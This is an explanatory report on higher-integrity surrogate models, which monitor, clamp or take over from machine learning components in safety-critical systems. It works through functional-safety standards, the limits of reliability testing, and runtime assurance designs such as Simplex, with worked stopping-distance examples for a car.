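# Higher-integrity surrogate models for machine learning components

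## What problem is a higher-integrity surrogate meant to solve?

A higher-integrity surrogate is a simple model that engineers pair with a machine learning component so that the system's safety depends on the simple model rather than the learned one. A learned component is a part whose behaviour comes from training on data, such as a neural network that finds pedestrians in camera images. It often does its job better than anything an engineer could write by hand, but engineers often cannot show that it fails rarely enough for a task in which a failure could injure or kill someone. They therefore build the surrogate to a stricter standard than the learned component could meet, and use it to check the learned component's output, limit that output, or take over the job.

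### Safety functions and integrity levels

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publishes the general standard IEC 61508, defines functional safety as the part of overall safety that depends on equipment operating correctly in response to its inputs. Its basic guide to the standard (IEC, 2004) uses the example of protecting an electric motor from overheating. A thermal sensor that cuts the power in time is functional safety. Heat-resistant insulation guards against the same hazard but is not functional safety, because it does not respond to inputs. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) defines a hazard as a circumstance with an unacceptably high risk of leading to harm.

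The guide's example is a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover, which someone has to lift to clean the blade. Hazard analysis determines the safety function, or what has to happen: when the cover rises by 5 mm or more, the motor loses power and a brake stops the blade within one second. Risk assessment then determines the safety integrity, or how dependably it has to happen, based on how bad the injury could be (a bruise or an amputated hand) and how often people lift the cover.

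A safety function can fail because a part wears out or breaks. This is a random hardware failure, and engineers can estimate its rate from records of many identical parts. A safety function can also fail because somebody made a mistake in the specification, design, software or maintenance. This is a systematic failure, and a design mistake is present in every copy of the product. In its overview of the standard, IEC (2022) cites a study by Britain's Health and Safety Executive of 34 incidents involving control systems, which traced 44% of them to the specification and another 15% to design and implementation. More than half of the incidents therefore came from mistakes made before the system was in use, though the sample is small and covers only chemical plants and machinery.

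The errors of a learned component are systematic too, since every car that runs the same network will misread the same image in the same way. It still makes sense to give the component a failure rate. Its faults are there from the start, but its inputs arrive in an unpredictable order, so the faults cause errors at random times. Butler and Finelli gave this explanation for ordinary software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, and it applies to learned components as well.

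IEC 61508 grades safety functions by safety integrity level, or SIL, from 1 (lowest) to 4 (highest). Each level has a target band for failures:

| Level | Probability of failure per demand | Dangerous failures per hour | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,000 to 10,000 |
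| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10,000 to 100,000 |

The per-demand figures apply to functions that act occasionally, such as an emergency shutdown, and the hourly figures apply to functions that act continuously or often. The risk reduction factor is 1 divided by the per-demand figure. If a plant without protection would kill one person about every 10 years, a SIL 1 function with a factor of 80 would reduce that to one person about every 800 years.

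An integrity level also reflects how rigorously a system is developed. To claim a higher one, developers usually need more redundancy, more rigorous testing and tighter constraints on design and operation, according to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025). In practice, a SIL claim for software is largely a claim about how people specified, built and reviewed it. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, found it odd that IEC 61508 sets a reliability target for each safety function but does not oblige anyone to demonstrate that the software meets its share. The standard recommends development methods instead. They knew of very few cases in which a developer had adequately demonstrated the software's reliability to an assessor.

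Strictly speaking, a SIL applies to a safety function, not a component. Software takes the level of the function it performs, as does any other software that engineers cannot show to be separate from it. Engineers therefore have a strong reason to put the safety function in a small component and keep it separate from everything else.

### Why a learned component struggles to earn a level

Conventional assurance starts from a specification, and a learned component does not have a complete one. Nobody can define in terms of pixels what it means for an image to contain a car, so the training data serve as the specification. No data set holds every combination of inputs, so, as the National Academies committee put it, "this specification will always be incomplete". Engineers have to assume that the component interpolates sensibly between examples, and sometimes it does not. The committee mentions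 a system for telling bears from dogs that turned out to treat background snow as evidence of a bear.

Learned components are also hard to review. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) compares a learned system with conventional software for automatic braking. For the conventional software, a designer decides in advance how the car will respond to each radar and speed reading, and writes those decisions into code that a colleague can check. For the learned system, training sets millions or billions of numerical weights instead, and a reviewer can learn almost nothing about what the car will do by reading them. In 2024, Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledged progress in linking clusters of artificial neurons to recognisable concepts, but judged it still some way from the understanding that assurance needs.

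Mathematical proof offers only limited help. Some methods can certify that a network's answer will not change under certain small alterations of its input, but the National Academies committee found that these methods cover narrow classes of alteration and do not scale to large networks. Bloomfield and Rushby add that people really want the network to perceive correctly, rather than just to be stable under small changes. The IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from a British engineering institution, describes a gap between the methods AI developers use and the very different ones that conventional safety standards recommend. Developers have to fill that gap with some other argument.

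### How much testing would it take?

The most natural alternative argument is to test the component for a very long time. If a system fails at a constant rate of λ times per hour, the chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). To be 99% confident that the true rate is below λ, an assessor needs a test that a system failing at exactly that rate would have only a 1% chance of completing without failure. Setting e^(−λT) = 0.01 gives λT = ln 100 ≈ 4.6, so the test must last about 4.6/λ hours without a failure. For 95% confidence, the factor is about 3.

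For the upper limit of SIL 1, 10⁻⁵ per hour, this comes to 460,000 hours. Fifty units running continuously would accumulate that in a little over a year. They would need about a century for SIL 3 and about a thousand years for SIL 4. Functions that act on demand are much easier to test. Ladkin and Littlewood's tables give 46,000 demands without failure for a failure probability of 10⁻⁴, which is laborious but conceivable if engineers can stage realistic demands.

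Two papers published in 1993 made the limits of testing widely accepted in the field. Butler and Finelli took a common requirement for life-critical systems, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission, and calculated the expected time until a test would produce one failure. It was 10¹⁰ hours, or more than a million years, with a single unit and 114 years with 10,000 units. They also examined whether developers could shorten the wait by fixing faults as they appeared and extrapolating the trend. When they fitted such a trend to data from six experimental programs, they found that the last fault that had to be fixed would have taken more than 100,000 years to appear in five of the programs and tens of thousands of years in the sixth.

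Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached the same conclusion with a Bayesian argument. An observer who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for t₀ hours without failure should put the chance of another t failure-free hours at t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 failure-free hours, for example, the chance of another 1,000 is one half.

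Even a fleet of ten thousand cars driving around the clock would need a little over five years to log the 460 million hours for SIL 4. Those hours count only if no dangerous failure occurs, and in the meantime the public shares the road with a system whose safety nobody has established. They also apply to only one version of the software. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that a repair can introduce a new fault, so only another long run without failure restores confidence. Retraining changes a network far more thoroughly than a typical repair changes a program, and the National Academies committee expects systems in open environments to need retraining repeatedly as they meet new kinds of object.

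Ladkin and Littlewood also insist that the mathematics applies only if the record has caught every failure and future inputs follow exactly the same distribution as past ones. In one of their examples, the developers of a program assured the assessors that it did not depend on GPS signals, but it soon stopped working as intended after the assessors switched on a GPS jammer. Learned components are especially vulnerable to changes in the mix of cases, which can reduce their accuracy. The National Academies committee describes this happening to medical imaging systems that developers train at a university hospital and then install in a hospital with different patients.

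Regulators nevertheless certify airliners, whose catastrophic failures must be rarer than about one in 10⁹ hours. Bloomfield and Rushby explain this by treating testing as only the last part of the evidence. If specification, review and verification have left an assessor 95% confident that a system contains no dangerous fault, n hours without failure justify expecting about 10n more. Without that prior confidence, they would give only even odds of another n. The manufacturer also does not need confidence in a whole lifetime of operation on the first day. If only a few aircraft will fly in the first year, confidence for 10⁵ hours may be enough, which takes about 10⁴ hours of testing. The first year's experience then supports the claim for the second.

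That route depends on what the assessor has good reason to believe before the test begins. For a learned component, the assessor has little basis for prior confidence, which would have to come from the specification and review that the component lacks. This seems to be the central problem, since conventional software cannot be tested to 10⁻⁹ per hour either. At its best, though, conventional software can be supported by other evidence, and the case for it is strongest when the software is small. However, Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but in 1993 they considered the set of such problems empty.

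### Moving the claim to a simpler model

When evidence is only available for simple components, engineers can try to design the system so that only those components have to be correct. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays inside a permitted block of airspace. A neural network can fly the aircraft while a conventional navigation system checks its position, and a conventional guidance system overrides the network if the aircraft leaves the block. The claim that the aircraft will stay within its limits then needs few or no assumptions about the network, because it depends on two systems that engineers already know how to specify, review and test.

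The arrangement works because the simple part only has to determine whether the aircraft is where it is allowed to be and how to bring it back, which is easier than finding the best way to fly the mission. The simple part's job is harder in other systems. A surrogate in a self-driving car, for example, has to locate other road users, which is difficult with conventional software.

The surrogate is the simpler and more rigorously developed model in such a pair, and it can play three roles. It can check each output of the learned component and reject those that could be dangerous. It can bound the learned component by computing a safe envelope, the set of outputs or system states it permits, and adjusting the component's output to stay within it. Or it can take over as a fallback controller and run the system itself, usually less well but safely. The monitor is the logic that decides whether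 to pass, adjust or reject the learned component's output.

Designers often combine the roles. Bloomfield and Rushby describe an example from nuclear power stations that involves no machine learning. An ordinary control system runs the plant, a limitation system intervenes to keep it within a safe envelope, and a shutdown system stops it if the other two fail. The safety claim rests on the shutdown system. Shutdowns are disruptive and expensive, so the limitation system is included to make them rarer.

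Some researchers instead try to gather enough evidence about the learned component, through better data, testing and analysis, to give it some credit in the safety argument. Bloomfield and Rushby treat the two approaches as ends of a spectrum and expect real systems to fall between them. A surrogate is most useful near the end where the learned component gets no credit.

In this report, the surrogate is always the trusted model, and it replaces or monitors the learned component. Many engineers use "surrogate" in the opposite sense, to mean a fast approximation, often a learned one, of a trusted but slow calculation, such as a simulation of airflow over a wing that takes hours to run.

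"Higher-integrity surrogate" is not a settled term, and most of the relevant work uses older names. A safety bag is an independent monitor that checks whether the main computer's actions are safe. Doer/checker describes the same arrangement, with the learned component as the doer. A safety cage mostly bounds the component's outputs. The Simplex architecture switches to a simpler controller when the advanced one gets into trouble. Runtime assurance is the broadest of these terms and covers both monitoring and any intervention that follows. Usage is loose, and what one author calls a cage another may call a checker.

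## How can a simple model check or limit a single output?

A surrogate is easiest to build for a component that returns one value or decision for each input, such as a distance, an angle or a label, because the monitor can judge each output as it arrives without predicting what the system will do next. For controllers of moving machinery, the limits must also account for the machine's motion, because the machine takes time to respond to a command.

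Suppose a learned model uses camera images of the road to estimate how much distance a car needs to stop. The car is travelling at 20 m/s, or 72 km/h. The surrogate is the textbook formula

d = vt + v²/(2a)

where v is the speed, t is the reaction time before braking starts and a is the deceleration. With a reaction time of 0.5 s, the car covers 10 m before it begins to slow down. The surrogate has no information about the road surface, so its designers assume only that the deceleration lies between 4 and 8 m/s². Braking then takes between 25 and 50 m, which gives a stopping distance of 35 to 60 m. A reviewer can check this calculation by hand.

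### Comparison, interval check and clamping

Let f(x) be the learned component's output for an input x. In a comparison, the surrogate produces its own answer, g(x), and the monitor accepts the learned output if

|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ τ

where τ is the tolerance. If the surrogate assumes a deceleration of 6 m/s², its answer is about 43 m. With a tolerance of 12 m, the monitor accepts any estimate from 31 to 55 m. If the outputs are labels rather than numbers, the monitor simply rejects the learned component's label when the surrogate's is different.

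An interval check does not need a single answer from the surrogate. It needs a lower bound L(x) and an upper bound U(x), both computed from the input, and the monitor accepts the output if

L(x) ≤ f(x) ≤ U(x).

With bounds of 35 and 60 m, the monitor accepts an estimate of 42 m but rejects one of 30 m, because the car could not stop in 30 m even with the strongest braking the designers allow for.

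Clamping uses the same bounds but moves the output to the nearest permitted value instead of rejecting it:

min(max(f(x), L(x)), U(x)).

An estimate of 42 m stays as it is, 30 m becomes 35 m, and 70 m becomes 60 m.

All three mechanisms appear in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), the Indian edition of the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469. It describes checking against a known boundary or an alternative model as a well-established way to detect faults. It also shows a conventional safety function that computes an acceptable range from the input and keeps an AI controller's output within that range.

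### Plausible outputs can still be wrong

The estimate of 42 m passes the interval check, but it is dangerous if the road is wet and the car needs 55 m to stop. On that road, a car that starts to react 42 m from an obstacle would hit it at about 39 km/h. The check catches only estimates outside the plausible range, and 42 m is inside that range because it would be a good estimate on a drier road. In this example, an estimate could be as much as 25 m too short and still pass.

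*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) defines a safety-related failure as an error in the model's output that later processing, such as a plausibility check, does not compensate for well enough to prevent an unsafe action. By this definition, the estimate of 42 m is a safety-related failure, while the estimate of 30 m is not, provided that the car does something safe after the rejection. Clamping would replace the estimate of 30 m with 35 m, the most optimistic value in the range, and so make it a failure too.

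Acting on the worst-case bound is the only way to remove the error. The car then always allows 60 m, whatever the network estimates. The safety claim now depends on the assumptions that the reaction time is at most 0.5 s and the deceleration is at least 4 m/s². If ice reduced the deceleration to 1 m/s², the car would need 210 m.

Unfortunately, this also makes the network redundant. The Bureau of Indian Standards report warns that simple limits can make a system behave just like its limiter, which cancels the benefit of using machine learning. One remedy is to narrow the range with a trustworthy measurement. If a dependable sensor could establish that the deceleration will be at least 6 m/s², the worst case would fall from 60 m to about 43 m. The sensor would need the same integrity as the rest of the surrogate.

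Another remedy is to have the network output a command instead of an estimate. Suppose it requests a gap to keep from any obstacle ahead, and the surrogate permits every gap of 60 m or more. Clamping raises a 42 m request to 60 m but leaves an 80 m request unchanged, so the network can still choose a longer gap for a smoother ride. Every permitted value is now safe to act on, whereas only one value in the original range of 35 to 60 m was true. Clamping therefore suits commands with a known safe envelope much better than estimates of an unknown quantity.

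Sometimes the trusted calculation is too slow to run in the vehicle. *Overestimation learning with guarantees* (2021) describes how to train a neural network that closely approximates a known function and provably never falls below it. Braking distance is one suggested application. A second network that never rises above the function would supply the lower end of the interval. However, the proof only relates the network to the function, so if the function overestimates grip, the upper bound on braking distance may be too short.

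### Choosing the tolerance

The learned component and the surrogate will disagree a little even when both are working properly. If the comparison's tolerance τ is smaller than this normal disagreement, it causes false interventions, in which the monitor overrides a safe output. A large tolerance, however, lets dangerous errors through. If the surrogate is never wrong by more than ε, an accepted output can be wrong by up to τ + ε.

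The rough physics model's single answer of 43 m could be 17 m too short, so even with a tolerance of zero, the check could accept an unsafe estimate. Comparing an estimate with a single answer needs an accurate surrogate, but an interval check can work with a crude one as long as its bounds contain the true value.

Suppose engineers improve the surrogate until its normal disagreement with the network follows a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 4 m. The network produces ten estimates per second, and a fault occasionally shifts its estimate by 15 m. The table shows how three tolerances would perform under these assumptions.

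| Tolerance | Sound estimates rejected | False interventions per hour | 15 m errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m | 4.6% | about 1,600 | 4% |
| 12 m | 0.27% | about 97 | 23% |
| 16 m | 0.006% | about 2 | 60% |

None of these is attractive. Changing the tolerance can make the monitor reject fewer sound estimates or miss fewer errors, but reducing both requires a better surrogate. If the standard deviation were 2 m, a tolerance of 8 m would reject 0.006% of sound estimates and miss about 0.02% of the 15 m errors.

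Engineers usually start from the rate of false interventions they can tolerate, because they can measure disagreement in normal operation, whereas dangerous errors are rare. Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, take this approach for a system that estimates an aircraft's position and orientation from camera images of a runway. They borrow it from satellite navigation, where receivers use spare satellite signals to detect a faulty one. They set the threshold from the permitted false-alarm rate, then ask how large an error could still go undetected.

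To answer that, they look for the kind of fault that shifts the position most while disturbing the check least. They calculate how large such a fault can be before the chance of missing it falls below a permitted level, convert that size into a position error, and add an allowance for ordinary noise. The result, called the protection level, is a bound on the error that should hold with a specified probability even if the check has missed a fault. If the protection level exceeds the alert limit, the largest error that is safe for the operation, the system reports that it is unavailable.

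The same reasoning applies to the car. With a tolerance of 12 m and a standard deviation of 4 m, a fault has to reach about 21 m before the monitor catches it 99% of the time. To be safe, the car would have to add at least 21 m to an estimate of 42 m. The resulting 63 m is worse than the 60 m from the physics bound alone.

Protection levels also depend on how often faults occur. Satellite navigation has historical fault records, but Bruvik and colleagues note that nothing comparable exists for neural networks that locate points in images. They assume that each point fails independently with the same probability, and leave measuring the real rate to later work.

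Because dangerous errors are rare, most rejections may be false even when the check is good. If a fraction p of outputs are wrong, and the monitor rejects a fraction d of the wrong outputs and a fraction a of the sound ones, then the share of rejections that are justified is

pd / (pd + (1 − p)a).

With p = 1%, d = 99% and a = 10%, this comes to only 9%. *MedPhysBench* (2026) found something similar when it tested language models as checkers of medical physics calculations, half of which contained a planted error. If only 1% of calculations were wrong, then for each of seven of the twelve models, at most 9% of alarms would point to a real error. For the five strongest checkers, the estimates ranged from 20% to 100%. These estimates are very uncertain because the test included only 150 correct calculations, so a few more or fewer false alarms would change them a lot. These checkers are far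 more complicated than a surrogate should be, but the same arithmetic applies to any monitor.

### What happens after a rejection

Rejecting an output only helps if the system then does something safe. ISO 26262, the car industry's version of IEC 61508, treats detecting an error and handling it as separate tasks. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) counts six detection methods and four handling methods among those the standard requires for software architecture design.

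The mildest response is to hold the last accepted value. At ten estimates per second, the car moves only 2 m between estimates, so a single rejection hardly matters. After five rejections in a row, it has travelled 10 m and may be on a different surface. The held value may also have been wrong already, since it only passed the same check. Designers therefore need to limit how long the system can hold a value.

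The monitor can also replace the network's output with the surrogate's value. For the stopping distance, this has to be the worst case of 60 m, because the middle estimate of 43 m could be as wrong as the network's.

Finally, the system can stop using the learned component. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (Morikawa and Matsubara, 2020) describes a monitoring design in which a safety mechanism either stops the learned software or outputs a safe value that the designers chose in advance. Morikawa and Matsubara argue that if this mechanism is sufficiently independent of the learned component, developers can treat the learned component as not safety-related and build the mechanism to the integrity level that the component would have needed.

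Cutting the power is a good response for a machine that is safe when stationary, but not for an aircraft on final approach. When the vision system that Bruvik and colleagues studied becomes unavailable, the aircraft relies on secondary instruments. A car might hold the last value for a fraction of a second, then assume 60 m, and pull over if the rejections continue. How readily it should intervene depends on the consequences of a false intervention.

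### Two published designs

The runway system began with *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025). Its neural network finds the four corners of a runway in an image and gives an uncertainty for each. A conventional program then finds the aircraft position and orientation that best fit those corners, and calculates where the real runway's corners would appear from there. If these calculated corners lie too far from the network's corners, given the uncertainties, the monitor rejects all four of the network's corners.

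They tested this on 1,261 validation images. For each image, they calculated the discrepancy once with the network's own output and once with the far end of the runway misplaced by 184 m. The two sets of discrepancies were clearly separated, because no aircraft position fits a runway of the wrong length. But they give no detection rate or false-alarm rate, and 184 m is a gross error, so we can infer little about how the check would handle a misplacement of 20 m.

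The check can also miss errors that affect all the corners together. Four corners supply eight coordinates, and the aircraft's position and orientation use up six of them, which leaves only two to reveal an inconsistency. If the network shifts the corners in a way that matches some other position, the monitor accepts them. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the check cannot detect perfectly correlated errors. The stopping-distance surrogate avoids this weakness because it uses the car's speed and never the network's output.

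Engert, Zaumseil and Brandmeier (2026), in *Physics-Based Plausibility Assessment of AI-Predicted Vehicle Parameters for Automotive Radar*, check a network that estimates which way another vehicle is pointing, which matters for predicting a crash. Their physics model calculates the radar reflections that a vehicle with the estimated position, size and heading should produce, including the distinctive signals from its spinning wheels. It repeats this for 21 headings, up to 10° either side of the network's estimate, and chooses the heading whose calculated reflections best match the measured ones.

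On 1,192 test frames, the correction method reduced the share of headings off by 5° or more from 23.7% to 15.9%, and the average error from 3.50° to 2.84°. All the recordings came from one test vehicle in an indoor facility. More than one frame in twenty started with an error of over 10°, too large for the method to correct fully. The method never rejects an estimate and always applies the correction that fits best, so it has no detection or false-alarm rate.

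Engert and colleagues also ran the physics model on its own, starting from the true heading, on the 7,324 frames they had used to set its parameters. The right correction was always zero, but the model changed the heading by 3.35° on average, almost as much as the network's average error on the test frames. The physics model makes the estimates more accurate overall, but it is too inaccurate to guarantee that any particular heading is safe to act on.

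## How does the pairing keep a moving system safe?

When a learned component controls a moving machine, a monitor that checks only the command cannot determine whether it is safe. Suppose a neural network sets a car's acceleration, and the monitor limits it to between −4 and +3 m/s². A command of zero, which keeps the speed constant, always passes. At 20 m/s, that command is harmless with 100 m of clear road ahead but leads to a crash with 61 m. In the worst case from the stopping-distance example, with a 0.5 s delay and braking at 4 m/s², the car needs 60 m to stop, and holding its speed for another tenth of a second leaves 59 m. The car hits the obstacle almost five seconds later, even if every later command is to brake.

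The limit fails because the car has momentum and its brakes respond late, so the mistake that causes a collision happens long before the car hits anything. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) therefore distinguishes between states that break no safety rule at present and the smaller set of states from which the system can keep obeying the rules. A car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything yet, but no command can prevent the crash. The monitor has to keep the car inside the smaller set.

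### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha and colleagues developed the Simplex architecture in the 1990s to let factories replace control software while it was running, a problem unrelated to machine learning. In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) describe a plant that never adopted a proven improvement because the last attempt to change the code had stopped production. They demonstrated the architecture on a computer that balanced an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless the controller keeps correcting it. They invited members of the audience to rewrite the control software during the demonstration and add any bugs they liked. By their account, the changes could improve the control but never degrade it.

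*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with a sorting program. A fast, unverified program sorts a list, and a simple test checks whether the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, a slower program that has been proved correct sorts the list instead. With a moving machine, there may be no way to check whether a command is correct. Sha points out that the monitor can still let the command through if the machine will be within its stability margin after carrying it out, because the simple controller can then recover.

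Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is complex software written for that aircraft, and its secondary controller uses the control laws of the 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

In a Simplex system with machine learning, the learned controller outputs a command in every control cycle. The monitor measures the machine's state, such as its position and speed, and selects either that command or the fallback controller's. Papers on Simplex usually call the learned controller the advanced or complex controller, the fallback controller the baseline or safety controller, and the monitor the decision module.

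The monitor's decision depends on the recoverable set, which contains the states from which the fallback controller can still keep the system safe. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) requires that no state in the set breaks a safety rule, and that the system never leaves the set if the fallback controller takes over inside it. The second condition rules out a fallback that avoids an obstacle for ten seconds and then hits it.

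For the car, the fallback controller simply brakes until the car stops. If s is the gap to a stationary obstacle and v is the speed, the recoverable set contains every state in which

s ≥ 0.5v + v²/8.

The right-hand side is the worst-case stopping distance again, which is 60 m at 20 m/s.

### When the monitor has to switch

The monitor has to switch to the fallback controller before the gap reaches 60 m, because it checks the state only once per control cycle and the learned controller can issue any command until the next check. The switch has to happen while recovery will still be possible after one more cycle of the worst command the learned controller could give.

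Suppose a cycle lasts 0.1 s and the car can accelerate at up to 3 m/s². In the worst case, the car starts the cycle at 20 m/s and ends it at 20.3 m/s. The distance it needs is then:

- 2.0 m during the cycle itself
- 10.2 m during the 0.5 s delay, at 20.3 m/s
- 51.5 m of braking from 20.3 m/s

This comes to about 63.7 m, so the monitor has to switch away from the learned controller at the first check where the gap is smaller. If the learned controller were still driving at 60 m, one cycle of full acceleration would leave the car 58 m from the obstacle, but it would need 61.7 m to stop. The car would hit the obstacle at about 20 km/h.

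This rule keeps the car safe whatever the network does. If a check finds a gap of at least 63.7 m at 20 m/s, the car will still be in the recoverable set at the next check. If the next check fails, the fallback controller takes over from a state that the previous check showed to be recoverable. The same argument applies at every speed and in every cycle, so a car that starts in the recoverable set never leaves it. The argument doesn't depend on how the network works or how it was trained, so developers can retrain it without repeating the proof.

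Designers can trade some performance for a simpler rule. According to *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*, a common technique is to shrink the recoverable set by the furthest the state could move in one timestep. If the car's top speed is 40 m/s, the gap can shrink by at most 4 m per cycle. Using that 4 m margin at every speed would move the switching point at 20 m/s from 63.7 to 65.7 m.

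The monitor can also wait longer if it accounts for the proposed command. If the learned controller's command is to hold speed, the car will cover exactly 2 m in the next cycle, and the monitor can accept the command at any gap down to 62 m. But the proof then also depends on the engine carrying out the command.

In either case, the monitor decides based on the machine's state, not on whether the command looks sensible. Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, argue that this gives a learned component the most freedom. A monitor that checks outputs against rules rejects any command that breaks them, even a good one that the rules' writers didn't foresee. If the machine's state changes slowly enough, a monitor that watches the effect on the machine can let unusual commands through and intervene at the last possible moment.

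### How engineers find the recoverable set

The car has only two state variables, its gap and its speed, and a formula gives its recoverable set exactly. Most machines are more complicated. The state of an aircraft includes its position, speed, orientation and rate of rotation, each in three dimensions. For such machines, engineers have three main ways of finding a set they can prove is recoverable, and each becomes difficult at a different point.

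One method is to find a Lyapunov function, which assigns a number to every state, much like a measure of energy. Under the fallback controller this number only falls, so a system that starts at 1 or below, for example, can never rise above 1. Engineers then look for the largest number for which every state at or below it obeys the safety rules.

Hobbs and colleagues illustrate this with a weight on a damped spring whose position x₁ and velocity x₂ must both stay between −1 and 1. They use the function

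V = 1.2x₁² + 0.2x₁x₂ + 1.1x₂².

Under the equations of motion, V changes at a rate of −0.2x₁² − 2x₂², which is negative everywhere except at the origin. The states with V ≤ 1 form an ellipse that fits inside the permitted square and covers about 69% of it. The monitor only has to evaluate one short formula per cycle. However, it would intervene unnecessarily in some recoverable states outside the ellipse.

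For linear systems, solvers can find such ellipses by treating the requirements as linear matrix inequalities, a standard kind of optimisation problem. For systems that obey polynomial equations, Hobbs and colleagues rate the amount of computation needed as moderate to high. For other systems, finding a suitable function is usually difficult. A related method uses barrier certificates, functions that mark out a boundary the system cannot cross but do not have to decrease everywhere inside it. Yang, Islam and colleagues use them in *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates* to find recoverable sets for systems that combine continuous motion with sudden changes of mode, such as a change of gear.

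Reachability analysis is a more direct method that calculates every state the system could reach from a given starting point, or every starting point from which it could be forced into danger. One version divides the range of each state variable into steps and solves an equation at every point of the resulting grid. It can give a much less conservative answer than an ellipse, but the grid grows very quickly as variables are added. With 100 steps per variable, the grid has 10,000 points for two variables and a trillion for six.

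The system can also do some of this calculation while it is running, when it only needs to consider states near the current one. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) describes a monitor for autonomous vehicles that calculates where the vehicle could go next. The monitor switches to the fallback controller if that region touches an obstacle or overlaps with the region another vehicle could reach. *Real Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design* combines a set calculated in advance with reachability analysis at run time. For an inverted pendulum with limited motor force, the usable region was 227% larger than with an earlier method, though a pendulum is one of the simplest systems in control engineering.

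The extra computation remains an obstacle for small onboard computers, according to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026). One remedy is to store a recoverable set and run the reachability analysis only when the next step would leave that set. Another is to check whole sequences of commands at run time and follow a stored safe sequence if the check does not finish in time.

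The third approach uses simulation instead of calculating a set. In every cycle, the monitor simulates what would happen if the fallback controller took over now. If the simulated system stays within the safety rules throughout and ends in a state known to be safe, the current state is recoverable. For a car, the safe end state is standing still in a safe place. An aeroplane cannot stop in mid-air, so its simulation might end in a circle that it can fly repeatedly.

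The F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, works this way, although the controller it supervises is a human pilot. It projects the path of one manoeuvre, rolling the wings level and pulling up at 5g, and carries it out if the path would meet the terrain or a buffer above it. Hobbs and colleagues describe an incident in May 2016 in which a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds before the system recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

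Simulation handles complicated machines much better than the other methods because it follows one path instead of mapping every state. It also adapts easily to new surroundings, since engineers only have to update its inputs. But its predictions become less accurate further into the future, and it checks the path only at separate points in time, so it could miss a violation between two points. Engineers can shorten the simulation by finding a larger set of safe end states in advance, but finding that set brings back some of the difficulty of the other methods.

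### Correcting the command instead of switching

A monitor can adjust the learned controller's command just enough to keep the system in the recoverable set, instead of switching to the fallback controller's command. Engineers usually do this with a control barrier function, h, which measures the remaining safety margin. The function is positive inside the set, zero on its boundary and negative outside.

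The command must satisfy the condition

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where dh/dt is the rate at which the margin changes and α is a positive constant that the designers choose. The margin is allowed to shrink, but more and more slowly as it runs out. If α is 1 per second, a margin of 10 m can shrink at no more than 10 m/s and a margin of 1 m at no more than 1 m/s. At the boundary, the margin cannot shrink at all, so the system never crosses it.

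In each cycle, the monitor solves a small optimisation problem. If u_L is the learned controller's command, the monitor looks for the command u that

minimises (u − u_L)², subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh,

and that the machine is physically able to carry out. If the learned command already meets the condition, the answer is the learned command itself.

The car shows how this works, if we leave out the braking delay to keep the algebra short. The margin is the gap minus the braking distance, or h = s − v²/8. The gap shrinks at a rate of v and the speed changes at a rate of u, so dh/dt = −v − vu/4. Putting this into the condition gives

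u ≤ −4 + 4αh/v.

With one command and one condition, the optimisation just clamps the command, but the limit now depends on the car's state. The table shows the limit at 20 m/s when α is 1 per second.

| Gap | Margin h | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 85 m | 35 m | +3 m/s² (no restriction) |
| 70 m | 20 m | 0 |
| 60 m | 10 m | −2 m/s² |
| 50 m | 0 m | −4 m/s² (full braking) |

Without the delay, a switching monitor would do nothing until the gap fell to about 53.5 m and would then brake fully. The barrier function starts to restrict the car gently, more than 30 m earlier. A larger α makes the barrier function act later and more sharply.

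The method only works if the barrier function allows for the car's momentum. If the designers chose h = s, the bare gap, then dh/dt would be −v, which does not contain the command, so the monitor would have nothing to adjust. With h = s − v²/8, full braking satisfies the condition whenever the margin is not negative, so the problem has a solution in all those cases. Finding a barrier function with this property for a complicated machine is about as hard as finding the machine's recoverable set. A computer that updates the command only ten times per second also has to allow for the motion between updates, as a switching monitor does.

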